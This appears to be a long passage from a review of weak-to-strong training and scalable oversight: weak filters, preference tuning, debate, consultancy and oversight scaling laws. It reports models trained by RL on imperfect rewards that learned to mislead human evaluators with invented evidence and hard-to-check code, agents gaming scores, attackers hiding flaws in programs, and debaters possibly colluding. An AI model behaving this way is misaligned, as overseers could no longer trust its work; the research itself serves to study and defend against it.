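The filter in *Trust Functions* is a small neural network that uses the weak model's internal activations at the end of an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. On chess, about 95% of the moves it selected were correct, although the weak model solved only 7% of the test puzzles. The 14-billion-parameter student trained on these moves scored 44.1%, compared with 39.9% for the model trained on an equal number of correct moves. Bootstrapping with the filter raised the student's score to 48.2%.

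Most of these students' advantage over training on ground truth came from the choice of puzzles, not from the weak moves being better than correct ones. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the weak moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same. The filter tended to select easier puzzles, but difficulty does not fully explain the advantage, since weakly labelled puzzles of matching difficulty gave only 35.9%. A fairer ceiling would use the same puzzles for both models, and the student still roughly matched that ceiling.

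However, the filter learned to recognise good moves from puzzles with known solutions, drawn from the same source. Ground truth therefore helped select the training data, and a real overseer of superhuman work would need a comparable set of solved problems. The filter also reads activations, which human overseers don't have. The paper's other experiments are less relevant here because one used multiple-choice questions and the other trained its students by reinforcement learning instead of imitation.

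Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, try to improve the weak answers by having several weak models write each one together. They train these models one after another on easy questions with known answers, and each new model concentrates on tokens that the previous ones got wrong. To answer a hard question, the models combine their probabilities for every next token, with model t receiving the weight

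α_t = log((1 − ε_t)/ε_t) + log(ε₀/(1 − ε₀))

where ε_t is its weighted error rate on tokens and ε₀ is the error rate of the original pretrained model. The weight is positive only if the new model makes fewer errors than the original. For example, with ε₀ = 0.4 and ε_t = 0.2, it is about 0.98.

The strong student then trains on the jointly written answers. Agrawal and colleagues report that students improved by up to 3.2% on questions like those in training and by up to about 2.4% on harder ones. Their PGR does not show whether the student beat its own prompted baseline. They use a small labelled set for calibration. On multiple-choice data, the method can replace the written answer with the nearest given option, which turns the task back into a choice among labels.

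### Having the strong model rewrite the answers

A strong model can learn more from its own writing than from a weaker model's, so researchers have also let the strong model write the training text, using weak answers only as a guide. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 on solutions it wrote after seeing four of Gemma's. Training on all of these solutions gave 58.6% on GSM8K, and training only on those whose final answer matched Gemma's gave 59.2%, so filtering with Gemma's answers added only 0.6 points in this first round. A second round raised the score to 60.1%, the best result of this stage with Gemma. All three scores were higher than the 56.5% that Llama 2 reached with its original prompt.

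Much of the remaining gain depends on the prompt. With four better-chosen examples, the strong model scored 64.1% before any training, and training on its filtered solutions then added just 0.7 points. Ground truth also affected some of the researchers' choices. The 60.1% is the best test-set score among three variants, and the variant they took forward, which was trained on both models' solutions, scored 56.0%. They trained for only one round on MATH because they had seen how inaccurate the selected solutions were.

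The researchers then used preference tuning, treating the strong model's most frequent answer as correct and training the model to prefer solutions that reached it. With Gemma as supervisor, this raised the score from 56.0% to 64.5%. The weak model's solutions helped at this stage, often as examples of what to avoid. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as supervisor, the same procedure added 3.6 points, but the gain vanished when both the preferred and the rejected solutions came from the strong model.

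Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, ask whether rewriting can ever remove the supervisor's errors completely. Some of them had proposed two forms of it in 2024: showing the strong model several weak question–answer pairs before it answers a new question, and asking it to correct one weak answer at a time. (Iterative label refinement, which the next section discusses, repeats such replacements over several rounds.)

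Their theory treats the strong model's output as a mixture of hidden concepts k, which might be personas or ways of approaching a task:

p(y|x) = Σ_k p(k|x) p(y|x, k)

The strong model already answers well within each concept, and it needs the weak supervisor only to indicate which concept the overseer wants. Training directly on weak answers conveys this but also teaches the supervisor's faults. After rewriting, the answers follow

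q_re(y|x) = Σ_k q̂(k|x) p(y|x, k)

where q̂(k|x) is the probability that the strong model settles on concept k after reading the weak answers. The quality within each concept is now the strong model's own, but it can still pick the wrong concept. Suppose the overseer wants a formal persona and the model recognises this from the examples nine times out of ten. One rewritten answer in ten will then come from some other persona, and collecting more questions will not reduce that share.

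Somerstep and colleagues prove that a better procedure exists under their assumptions. It learns the concepts from the strong model's output and their proportions from the weak answers, then matches the two. They call it idealised and doubt that it would be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, where nobody has a list of the concepts.

The researchers tested a simple version by teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona, using weak answers from four smaller open models. Training on the weak answers lowered accuracy. Rewriting preserved accuracy but transferred only part of the persona. The third method grouped the strong model's own answers into clusters and fine-tuned the model on the cluster that most resembled the weak answers, which taught the persona without loss of accuracy. The researchers call this a toy problem, and a persona is much easier to recognise than correct reasoning.

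These experiments meet condition 1 because they train the strong model on written answers, and mathematics and chess provide the independent scores that condition 4 requires. They fail condition 2 when they use correct answers to train the filter or select the data, and they can meet condition 5 only if they report the strong model's score before training. The written solutions are open-ended, but people can check them, so the experiments meet only half of condition 3 and do not test condition 6.

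## Training a strong model on a weaker model's preferences

Judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A manager who could not write a database query may still notice that one of two queries returns an empty table. Preference tuning uses this difference by having the strong model write candidate answers and the weak model pick the better of two. Developers then train the strong model on these comparisons, so it can learn from answers that the weak model could not have written. The strong model also doesn't have to copy the weak model's style and reasoning. Such copying did a lot of harm when Llama 2 was trained on Gemma's solutions.

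Preference tuning can also leave a student worse than its supervisor, because it moves the student towards whatever the supervisor prefers, including wrong answers that merely look right. A student that perfectly imitates the supervisor's answers ends up no worse than the supervisor.

### How comparisons become a training target

Most methods assume a simple relation between scores and choices, the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the overseer picks A with probability

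P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives A about 73%. Developers fit a reward model by adjusting its scores until these probabilities match the overseer's choices. Reinforcement learning then changes the strong model π to make the following quantity as large as possible on average:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Here π_ref is the model before preference tuning. The second term is a penalty for moving away from that starting point, and β sets its size. DPO aims at the same optimum. For a question x on which the overseer preferred answer y_w to answer y_l, its loss is

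−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more probable than it was at the start, and the rejected answer less probable.

A strong model trained on a weaker overseer's preferences can favor a wrong answer more often than the overseer does. Suppose the overseer prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one in 70% of comparisons. A well-fitted reward model then scores the wrong answer higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e^(0.85/β). If the strong model initially gave the wrong answer 10% of the time and the correct one otherwise, a β of 1 raises the wrong answer's share to about 21%. A β of 0.1, which two of the studies below use, raises it to 99.8%, well above the overseer's 70%.

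Real training stops well short of the optimum, so the effect is usually smaller. It is an example of overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has begun to fall.

### How accurate weak reward models are

Burns and colleagues tested only the first half of this process, training the reward model. Students trained on weak models' preference labels for ChatGPT replies usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size.

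When the models were far apart in size, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping at the best moment added about 5 percentage points of PGR. Combining this with initial fine-tuning on the chat replies themselves brought PGR to 30–40%, which is competitive with the results on language tasks and chess. Both results rely on ground truth to choose when to stop, which Burns and colleagues call cheating. They also point out that some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the initial fine-tuning could have leaked knowledge to the student.

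"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" didn't study the reinforcement-learning step, so it trained no generator on the weak labels. From the low PGR (performance gap recovered), it concludes that RLHF in its simple form will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. The worry is reasonable, but low accuracy doesn't prove it, because a mediocre reward model may still improve a chat model that has a lot of room for improvement.

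The 2026 experiment in which Claude agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences has the same limitation, because the student learned only to pick the better of two replies.

On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic limits its claim about automated research to "outcome-gradable" problems, where the agents' results can be scored. It also reports that the agents gamed the score in ways the researchers had not expected, and argues that the hard part is now finding metrics that agents can optimize without overfitting to them. Designers of reward models face the same difficulty.

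### A very small model as the judge

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, did train generators, and their results look much better. Their weak overseer was OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters. They tuned it on part of a collection of dialogues in which crowd workers had marked the more helpful and harmless of two replies. In the remaining dialogues, they replaced the human verdicts with the small model's. They treated as preferred the reply whose probability under the small model had risen more during its preference tuning. Other researchers use this signal directly as a reward for larger models.

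The students had between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters. Tao and Li first fine-tuned each one on the replies the small model had chosen, then trained it with DPO for one pass over the comparisons. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same pairs of replies, using the human verdicts instead.

A separate reward model, built on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, scored the students' replies. The 1.3-billion-parameter student scored about 2.2 before tuning, 4.84 after training on weak preferences, and 4.63 after training on human ones. When Tao and Li repeated the experiment with five other random divisions of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. The difference between the averages is smaller than the usual spread between runs. GPT-4, comparing replies to 100 prompts, preferred each kind of student's replies about half the time. Weak preferences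 therefore worked about as well as human ones here, but there is little evidence that they worked better.

Even a tie is surprising, since the small model agreed with the crowd workers on only 60.6% of the pairs. Tao and Li attribute this to the human verdicts being unreliable as well. Where the small model and the crowd workers disagreed, the scoring reward model agreed with the small model 44.3% of the time. Many of these pairs were close calls. When GPT-4 was asked about each pair ten times, it gave its more common verdict 66% of the time on average, compared with 84% for pairs on which the small model and the crowd workers agreed. Tao and Li also object to Burns and colleagues measuring success by accuracy at predicting human preferences, since those preferences may be noisy.

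In another experiment, they trained a student only on the pairs where the small model had contradicted the crowd workers. On average, the scoring reward model also rated the "preferred" replies in this set lower than the rejected ones, at 5.17 against 5.53. The student still scored 4.01, achieving about two thirds of the improvement that the full set produced. Most of the gain therefore did not require correct preferences. It probably came from learning what an assistant's reply usually looks like, which the student could do from either reply in a pair.

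The choice of judge also made little difference. Judges with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters led to nearly the same score, and prompting GPT-4 for its preferences sometimes worked worse than using the smallest judge. Tao and Li take this as evidence that a small judge trained for the task is good enough. But if the score barely depends on the judge's quality, a good score is weak evidence that the judge was good.

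The candidate replies also came from an existing dataset. The student never wrote replies for the small model to judge, so it had little chance to learn which bad replies the small model would accept.

### Preference tuning after flawed demonstrations

In a stricter test, the student writes the candidates and is scored on problems with known answers. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) reports such a test on school mathematics (GSM8K) and SQL database queries. GPT-4o scored the responses to a third set, which mixed general instructions with unsafe requests.

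In their experiments, the overseer is unreliable at both stages of training. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers to half of the questions, then used its answers to the other half as flawed demonstrations. They also made a judge from the same small model by training it to tell a correct answer from worse ones that the small model had written earlier in its training. The four supervisor–student pairs used models with 2, 7 and 70 billion parameters. On mathematics, for example, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma supervised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, and the Mistral supervised a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

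After supervised fine-tuning on the flawed demonstrations, the student did better than its supervisor in every pair, but far worse than the same model trained on correct answers. Ye and colleagues then ran several rounds of DPO. In each round, the student wrote new answers, the small judge compared them, and the student trained on the judge's preferences. These rounds improved performance little or not at all, and in some cases reduced it.

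The researchers had already made the task somewhat easier for DPO by keeping only the 15% of verdicts about which the judge was most confident. With the 2-billion-parameter supervisor, accuracy on mathematics after one round was 36% using this selection and 32% using all the verdicts.

To find the cause, they replaced the judge on the mathematics task with an oracle that checked answers against the ground truth. DPO now worked, even when it started from the student trained on flawed demonstrations. With the oracle, a small β gave the best results, because the student could move far from its starting point and unlearn the mistakes in the demonstrations. With the weak judge, a small β made the student worse, and only a suitably large one produced any improvement. When half the verdicts came from each judge, the results fell in between.

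A student trained on flawed demonstrations needs large changes, but large changes toward a flawed judge's preferences do harm. Setting β high enough to prevent the harm also prevents most of the correction. The best β depends on how reliable the judge is, which the developers of a superhuman model would not know.

The judge may have been at a disadvantage because it learned by comparing reference answers with a small model's mistakes. During DPO, it had to compare two answers by a larger model, whose mistakes are probably harder to spot. Human overseers would face a similar change as models improve.

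### Using comparisons to repair the demonstrations

Ye and colleagues' alternative, iterative label refinement, spends the same comparisons on improving the training data. One round goes as follows:

1. The researchers split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a copy of the strong model on each.
2. Each copy answers the questions in the half that it has not seen. On questions from its own half, it would tend to repeat the mistakes it had just learned.
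3. The weak overseer compares each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Where the overseer prefers the new answer, it replaces the demonstration. In the model experiments, at most 15% of the demonstrations change in a round, starting with those about which the overseer is most confident.
5. The researchers fine-tune the original pretrained model afresh on the revised data.

The method relies on the earlier finding that students often outperform their demonstrations. A new answer can improve the data only where it differs from the old one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for students trained on labels. The student's expected error is at most the teacher's, minus a measure of how far the two disagree, plus a residual, so disagreement helps only when the residual is small.

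Even a poor overseer can improve the data, as long as the new answers are at least as accurate as the old ones. Suppose that only the new answer is correct for 120 questions, and only the old one is correct for 100. An overseer that picks the correct answer 60% of the time in both groups gains 72 correct demonstrations and loses 40, for a net gain of 32. An overseer that picks correctly less than 50% of the time could make the data worse.

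Choosing between two finished answers also amplifies errors from the overseer's blind spot much less than optimising a score does. In the example with the confident wrong answer, if the strong model writes two answers and the overseer chooses one, the wrong answer's share rises from 10% to 13.6%, compared with 99.8% when optimising a score. The error can still build up over several rounds.

Label refinement outperformed DPO in all four pairs. On mathematics, it improved the 70-billion-parameter student more than the 7-billion-parameter one. Its students also moved further from the first fine-tuned model than the DPO students did, without the decline that large changes had caused under DPO. Ye and colleagues attribute this to training each student from the pretrained model, so that it doesn't directly inherit the previous student's errors.

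The overseer's judgments did contribute to performance, which fell when the researchers replaced a share of the demonstrations in each round without using those judgments. With an oracle as the overseer, the accuracy of the demonstrations approached or exceeded that of the model trained on ground truth. Anything that made a weak overseer's comparisons more reliable, such as a debate between two models, might therefore help this method more than it would help DPO.

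### People working against the clock

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with people. Online workers had one to two minutes to write a response to an everyday instruction and were not allowed to look anything up. Their 1,000 responses served as the demonstrations for a 70-billion-parameter model. Workers then had between 30 seconds and a minute to decide which of two responses was more honest and helpful, in two rounds for each method.

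Some demonstrations were plainly wrong. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, a machine learning method, described a natural forest missing from maps. The model wrote a correct explanation, and another worker chose it as the replacement. In both rounds, workers preferred the model's response with at least moderate confidence for more than 20% of the instructions, although they chose it less often in the second round.

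Label refinement again improved the model faster and more steadily than DPO. With a large β, DPO improved the model slowly, and with a small β the model improved quickly and then levelled off. This pattern most resembled the simulations in which the demonstrations were flawed but the comparisons were reliable. The time limit made people write badly, but apparently they could still tell which response was better. The human study therefore provides little evidence about unreliable human comparisons, and the paper suggests using harder tasks or shorter limits. The scores also come from GPT-4o, since these instructions have no single correct response.

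In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models by reinforcement learning on imperfect rewards, then asked people with limited time to judge whether the models' output was correct. These people did not supply the training rewards.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. One reward model for this task was trained on judgements of such arguments by people with no time limit, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare replies from two models. The second task was to write programs for APPS, a set of difficult coding problems. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest of the problem's tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly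 checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own, and the correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

After training, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a passage, and 10 students of computer science or electronics had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had produced each output. The table gives the results before and after reinforcement learning. The last column includes only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

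| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases, and in the first, evaluators' accuracy fell below chance. They had not become careless. On the passages, they used their full three minutes with both versions, and on the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output and wrote slightly more tests for it.

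The trained models' errors were harder to spot. On the passages, their arguments used more convincing invented evidence, including statistics, and consistently supported one answer, whereas the earlier version's arguments sometimes switched from one option to the other. In the coding task, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, and their more tangled structure made them hard to check by reading. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official ones, while the earlier model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones.

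Reinforcement learning does not have this effect with every reward. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the effect. The imperfect rewards also seem to have failed to penalize the kinds of errors that people miss, because models trained on those rewards misled people whose judgments were not used in training.

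The researchers tried to detect wrong programs automatically from the model's internal activations. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own model.

### Why the results disagree

Tao and Li found weak preferences as useful as human ones, Ye and colleagues found that they added almost nothing, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that imperfect rewards made a model more misleading. These findings differ partly because of how the outcomes were scored. If Wen, Zhong and colleagues had measured only human approval, all three of their training runs would have looked like clear improvements. Tao and Li relied on reward models and GPT-4, which can also reward an answer for sounding convincing. They got the same result with two other reward models, but those might share the same weakness. By contrast,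 an answer in school mathematics is right or wrong however well the model presents it.

However, scoring cannot fully explain why the results differ. On the general instructions, Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the final output, much as Tao and Li used GPT-4, and DPO on weak preferences still failed to help.

The remaining difference is how hard each study optimised against its overseer. Tao and Li's students made one pass over replies that others had written. Ye and colleagues' students wrote new answers in every round, so each round could shift them further towards answers that the judge overrated. In the experiments of Wen, Zhong and colleagues, reinforcement learning rewarded the model's own new output throughout training. The effect of β fits this account, since a small value worked best for Tao and Li but did harm with Ye and colleagues' weak judge. The studies also differ in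 their tasks, models and starting points, so comparing them cannot establish whether optimisation explains their different results.

Comparisons within a single study are better evidence. Ye and colleagues kept the mathematics task and the student fixed and varied only the judge and the value of β. Giving the student more freedom to change helped when the judge was reliable but did harm when it was unreliable. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues replaced an imperfect reward with true correctness, most of the misleading effect disappeared. An imperfect overseer therefore seems most dangerous when combined with strong optimisation, and a method that looks safe after light tuning may fail with longer training.

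Burns and colleagues asked for a test that uses reinforcement learning against a reward model learned from weak labels, and none of the three studies runs exactly that test. Ye and colleagues used DPO and leave the version with a separate reward model for later work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning, but their rewards came from people and program tests, not from a model weaker than the student.

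Of the experiments in this section, Ye and colleagues' work on mathematics and SQL comes closest to meeting the six conditions. It trains a generator on a weaker model's signals and scores the generator independently, although ground truth helped determine which verdicts to keep. Tao and Li's study lacks the independent scores that condition 4 requires. Wen, Zhong and colleagues' study does not meet condition 2, because its rewards do not come from a weaker overseer. None of these experiments tests condition 6, because people can check the answers in all of the tasks.

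## Weak judges assessing strong models' answers

When preference tuning fails, the cause can be bad verdicts, too much optimisation against them, or both. One line of research studies the verdicts alone. The strong model's weights stay fixed while it answers questions or argues about them, and researchers count how often a weaker judge, either a smaller model or a person, reaches the correct verdict. They mostly compare three arrangements:

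- In direct question-answering, the judge works alone.
- In consultancy, one strong model argues for an answer, and the judge can question it.
- In debate, two strong models (usually copies of the same one) argue for opposite answers, and the judge chooses between them.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. A judge who could not find the flaw in an argument might still recognise it once an opponent pointed it out.

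### Debate, consultancy and the judge alone

At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared the three arrangements on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024). Every question had two possible answers, one of them correct.

In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see, and software checked whether the passages they quoted appeared in it. In five others, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so a weaker judge was at a disadvantage only in knowledge and reasoning. These tasks covered college-level exam questions, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and very difficult science. The ninth task combined text with images.

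Gemini Pro 1.5 served as the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and, for a comparison with no gap in ability, Gemini Pro 1.5. Debates lasted three rounds.

Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all three kinds of task. However, consultancy is easy to beat in this design because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believed it would score 50%. Consultancy may also have done poorly because the consultant obscured relevant evidence. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), this caused many of the judges' errors in experiments with people.

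Comparing debate with the judge working alone is a harder test, and the results depended on the task. The table compares each judge's performance with a debate and with no help. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if debate had no effect.

| Judge | Tasks with a hidden article | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
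| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | better | worse |

On the image task, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11). The only positive result on a task with no article hidden from the judge (p = 0.037) is weak evidence, because a p-value of that size can easily occur by chance among several comparisons.

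In an earlier study where judges could not see the article, Khan and colleagues (2024) reported that debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and of human judges from 60% to 88%. But much of this benefit may come from giving the judge information that the experiment had withheld. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that every judge did best when it simply read the article. They also point out that in the earlier study, verified quotations alone helped judges more than quotations combined with arguments. Tasks with nothing hidden more closely resemble overseeing a superhuman model, because the overseer might have all the documents and still not understand them.

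The researchers read 24 debates in which the strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 debates about formal logic, the judge chose wrongly because of its own logical mistakes, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly without convincing the judge. In 6 of the 12 debates about misconceptions, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had adopted a reading that suited its answer.

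Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict either made no significant difference or lowered their accuracy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspect that the weaker judges followed their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. They also suspect that judges would improve if trained on debates, which probably differ from most of their existing training data.

### Letting the strong model choose its side

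Developers would normally want a model to defend the answer it considers correct, so the same study examined "open" consultancy and debate, in which the consultant or one of the debaters argues for the answer it would have given on its own. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions.

These figures show how misleading a judge's overall accuracy can be. On the text questions with nothing hidden, a judge that always agreed with the model would score 84% without catching any errors. The judges in open consultancy had this weakness, as they were about as convinced by the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right.

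In open debate, judges did somewhat worse when the model had chosen correctly but much better when it had chosen incorrectly. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues argue that detecting the strong model's errors probably matters most if the judges' verdicts will be used in training, because a judge that accepts those errors would reinforce them.

### From verdicts to training data

Judge accuracy measures the quality of the training signal a judge could provide, but it does not measure what a generator would learn from that signal. The quality of the training data also depends on how often the strong model is right, so judge accuracy alone does not determine it.

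Suppose a strong model writes 100 candidate answers to difficult problems, and 10 of them are correct. A judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. It therefore accepts 8 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, so only 8/26, or about 31%, of the accepted answers are correct, although 80% of the judge's verdicts were right. In general, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

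ca / (ca + (1 − c)b)

where c is the share of candidates that are correct, a is the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers, and b is the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If half of the candidates were correct, the same judge would produce training data that was 80% correct. With 90% correct candidates, the figure would be about 97%. A test with two answers per question, argued equally often, corresponds to the 50% case, and so says little about problems that the generator usually gets wrong.

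When correct answers are rare, reducing false acceptances helps most. In the example, accepting every correct answer would raise the share of correct answers in the training data only from 31% to 36%. Halving the acceptance rate for wrong answers, from 20% to 10%, would raise it to 47%. A judge that rejected everything would be 90% accurate but leave no training data.

Reinforcement learning can instead use the judge's probability of accepting an answer as the reward. In the example, a correct answer then gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2, so training initially favours correct answers even though most accepted answers are wrong. But the model may again overoptimise, learning to give rare kinds of wrong answer that the judge accepts nearly every time.

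### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate improves the labels that a weak judge would give in training. A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it. A second instance of the model acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree, and the judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The paper compared this with open consultancy, in which the judge saw the same solution and defence but no critic.

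The tasks were competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles written out as grids. Both have independent scoring, and the judge saw the whole problem. The researchers measured the judge's verdicts by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by accepting everything.

| Task | Strong model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
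|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

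The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and where the judge checked its objections. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling them apart, and the judges checked solutions much less often once a critic had commented. They tended to summarise its objections without testing them. The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain these results, because it was almost the same in the first two rows, yet the critic helped in only one of them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

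In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often with the critic, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In the example with 100 candidates, a 10-point reduction would have raised the share of correct solutions in the training data from 31% to 47%. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had also found when they reduced three rounds to one.

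### Judges as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how success changes as the overseer and the overseen model become more capable. They treated oversight as a game and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. An overseer with rating E_G beats an opponent with rating E_H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the model it oversees has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance. The researchers rated each model separately in the two roles and compared these ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena.

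In debates about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but, as debaters, were no better at misleading the judge. The pattern was similar on two other datasets, while on a fourth, ability made little difference in either role. These results are encouraging for debate as an oversight method. In another game, one model, the attacker, hid a flaw in a computer program and another inspected the program. General ability helped the attacker more than the inspector, mainly because stronger attackers more often produced a flawed program that still passed its tests.

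Engels and colleagues also calculated how often oversight would succeed if developers closed a large gap in steps, with each model overseeing a somewhat stronger one, as in the bootstrapping experiments with chess. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 51% of the time. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they calculated a success rate of 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. The rates were even lower for stronger systems.

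A method that fails nearly half the time is not an adequate safeguard, and even these figures may be optimistic. They depend on the assumption that a model can be trusted as an overseer once it has passed its own step. The debate results also depend on the two debaters genuinely competing, but advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Errors that judge and generator share

A judge's average false acceptance rate can also be misleading if the generator tends to make mistakes the judge misses. In the example with 100 candidates, suppose the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers in general but 50% of this generator's wrong answers. It would then accept 45 wrong answers along with the 8 correct ones, and only 15% of the training data would be correct.

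Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' errors are. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two models that each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. The full version uses the models' probabilities and distinguishes between different wrong answers to the same question.

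The researchers had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a large Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate when the same questions came with answer options (51% against 41%). Similarity and marks were still correlated, at 0.35 to 0.65, after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

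A judge from another company may still make the same mistakes as the model it assesses. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar errors, even in comparisons between models from different developers. If this trend continues, judges will increasingly share the blind spots of the models they assess. The finding is a correlation, and the researchers measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, so it may not fully apply to errors in long answers.

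Similarity between models also matters in training. In weak-to-strong experiments on 15 classification tasks, students gained more from supervisors whose errors differed from their own, although the correlation between similarity and gain weakened from −0.85 to −0.35 once the researchers accounted for the accuracy gap between the two models. On questions the supervisor got right and the strong ceiling model got wrong, students answered correctly 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge the supervisor passed on, which would mean the strong ceiling is not a true upper limit. Some of those correct answers may be due to chance, since two training runs of the same model can also differ on borderline questions.

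A human overseer's errors may resemble a model's less closely, which would be an advantage, although imitation saliency could reduce it.

### Using debates to train the weak supervisor

The most direct way to connect judging with training is to fine-tune a strong student on the judge's verdicts. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes this method for science questions. Two auxiliary models argue for and against a proposed answer. A weak model reads their final explanations and labels the answer, and the student learns from these labels.

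Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used debate earlier, while training the weak supervisor. Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model debated each question for three turns. The researchers then fine-tuned four 7-billion-parameter models on ground truth, adding a transcript of a different debate to each model's questions. They averaged the four models' predictions to produce the weak labels for the 14-billion-parameter student.

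All four tasks were binary classification. The method achieved a higher performance gap recovered (PGR) than the confidence term from the 2023 experiment on every task: 76% versus 41% on science questions, 69% versus 56% and 57% versus 17% on two reading tasks, and 70% versus 35% on chat preferences.

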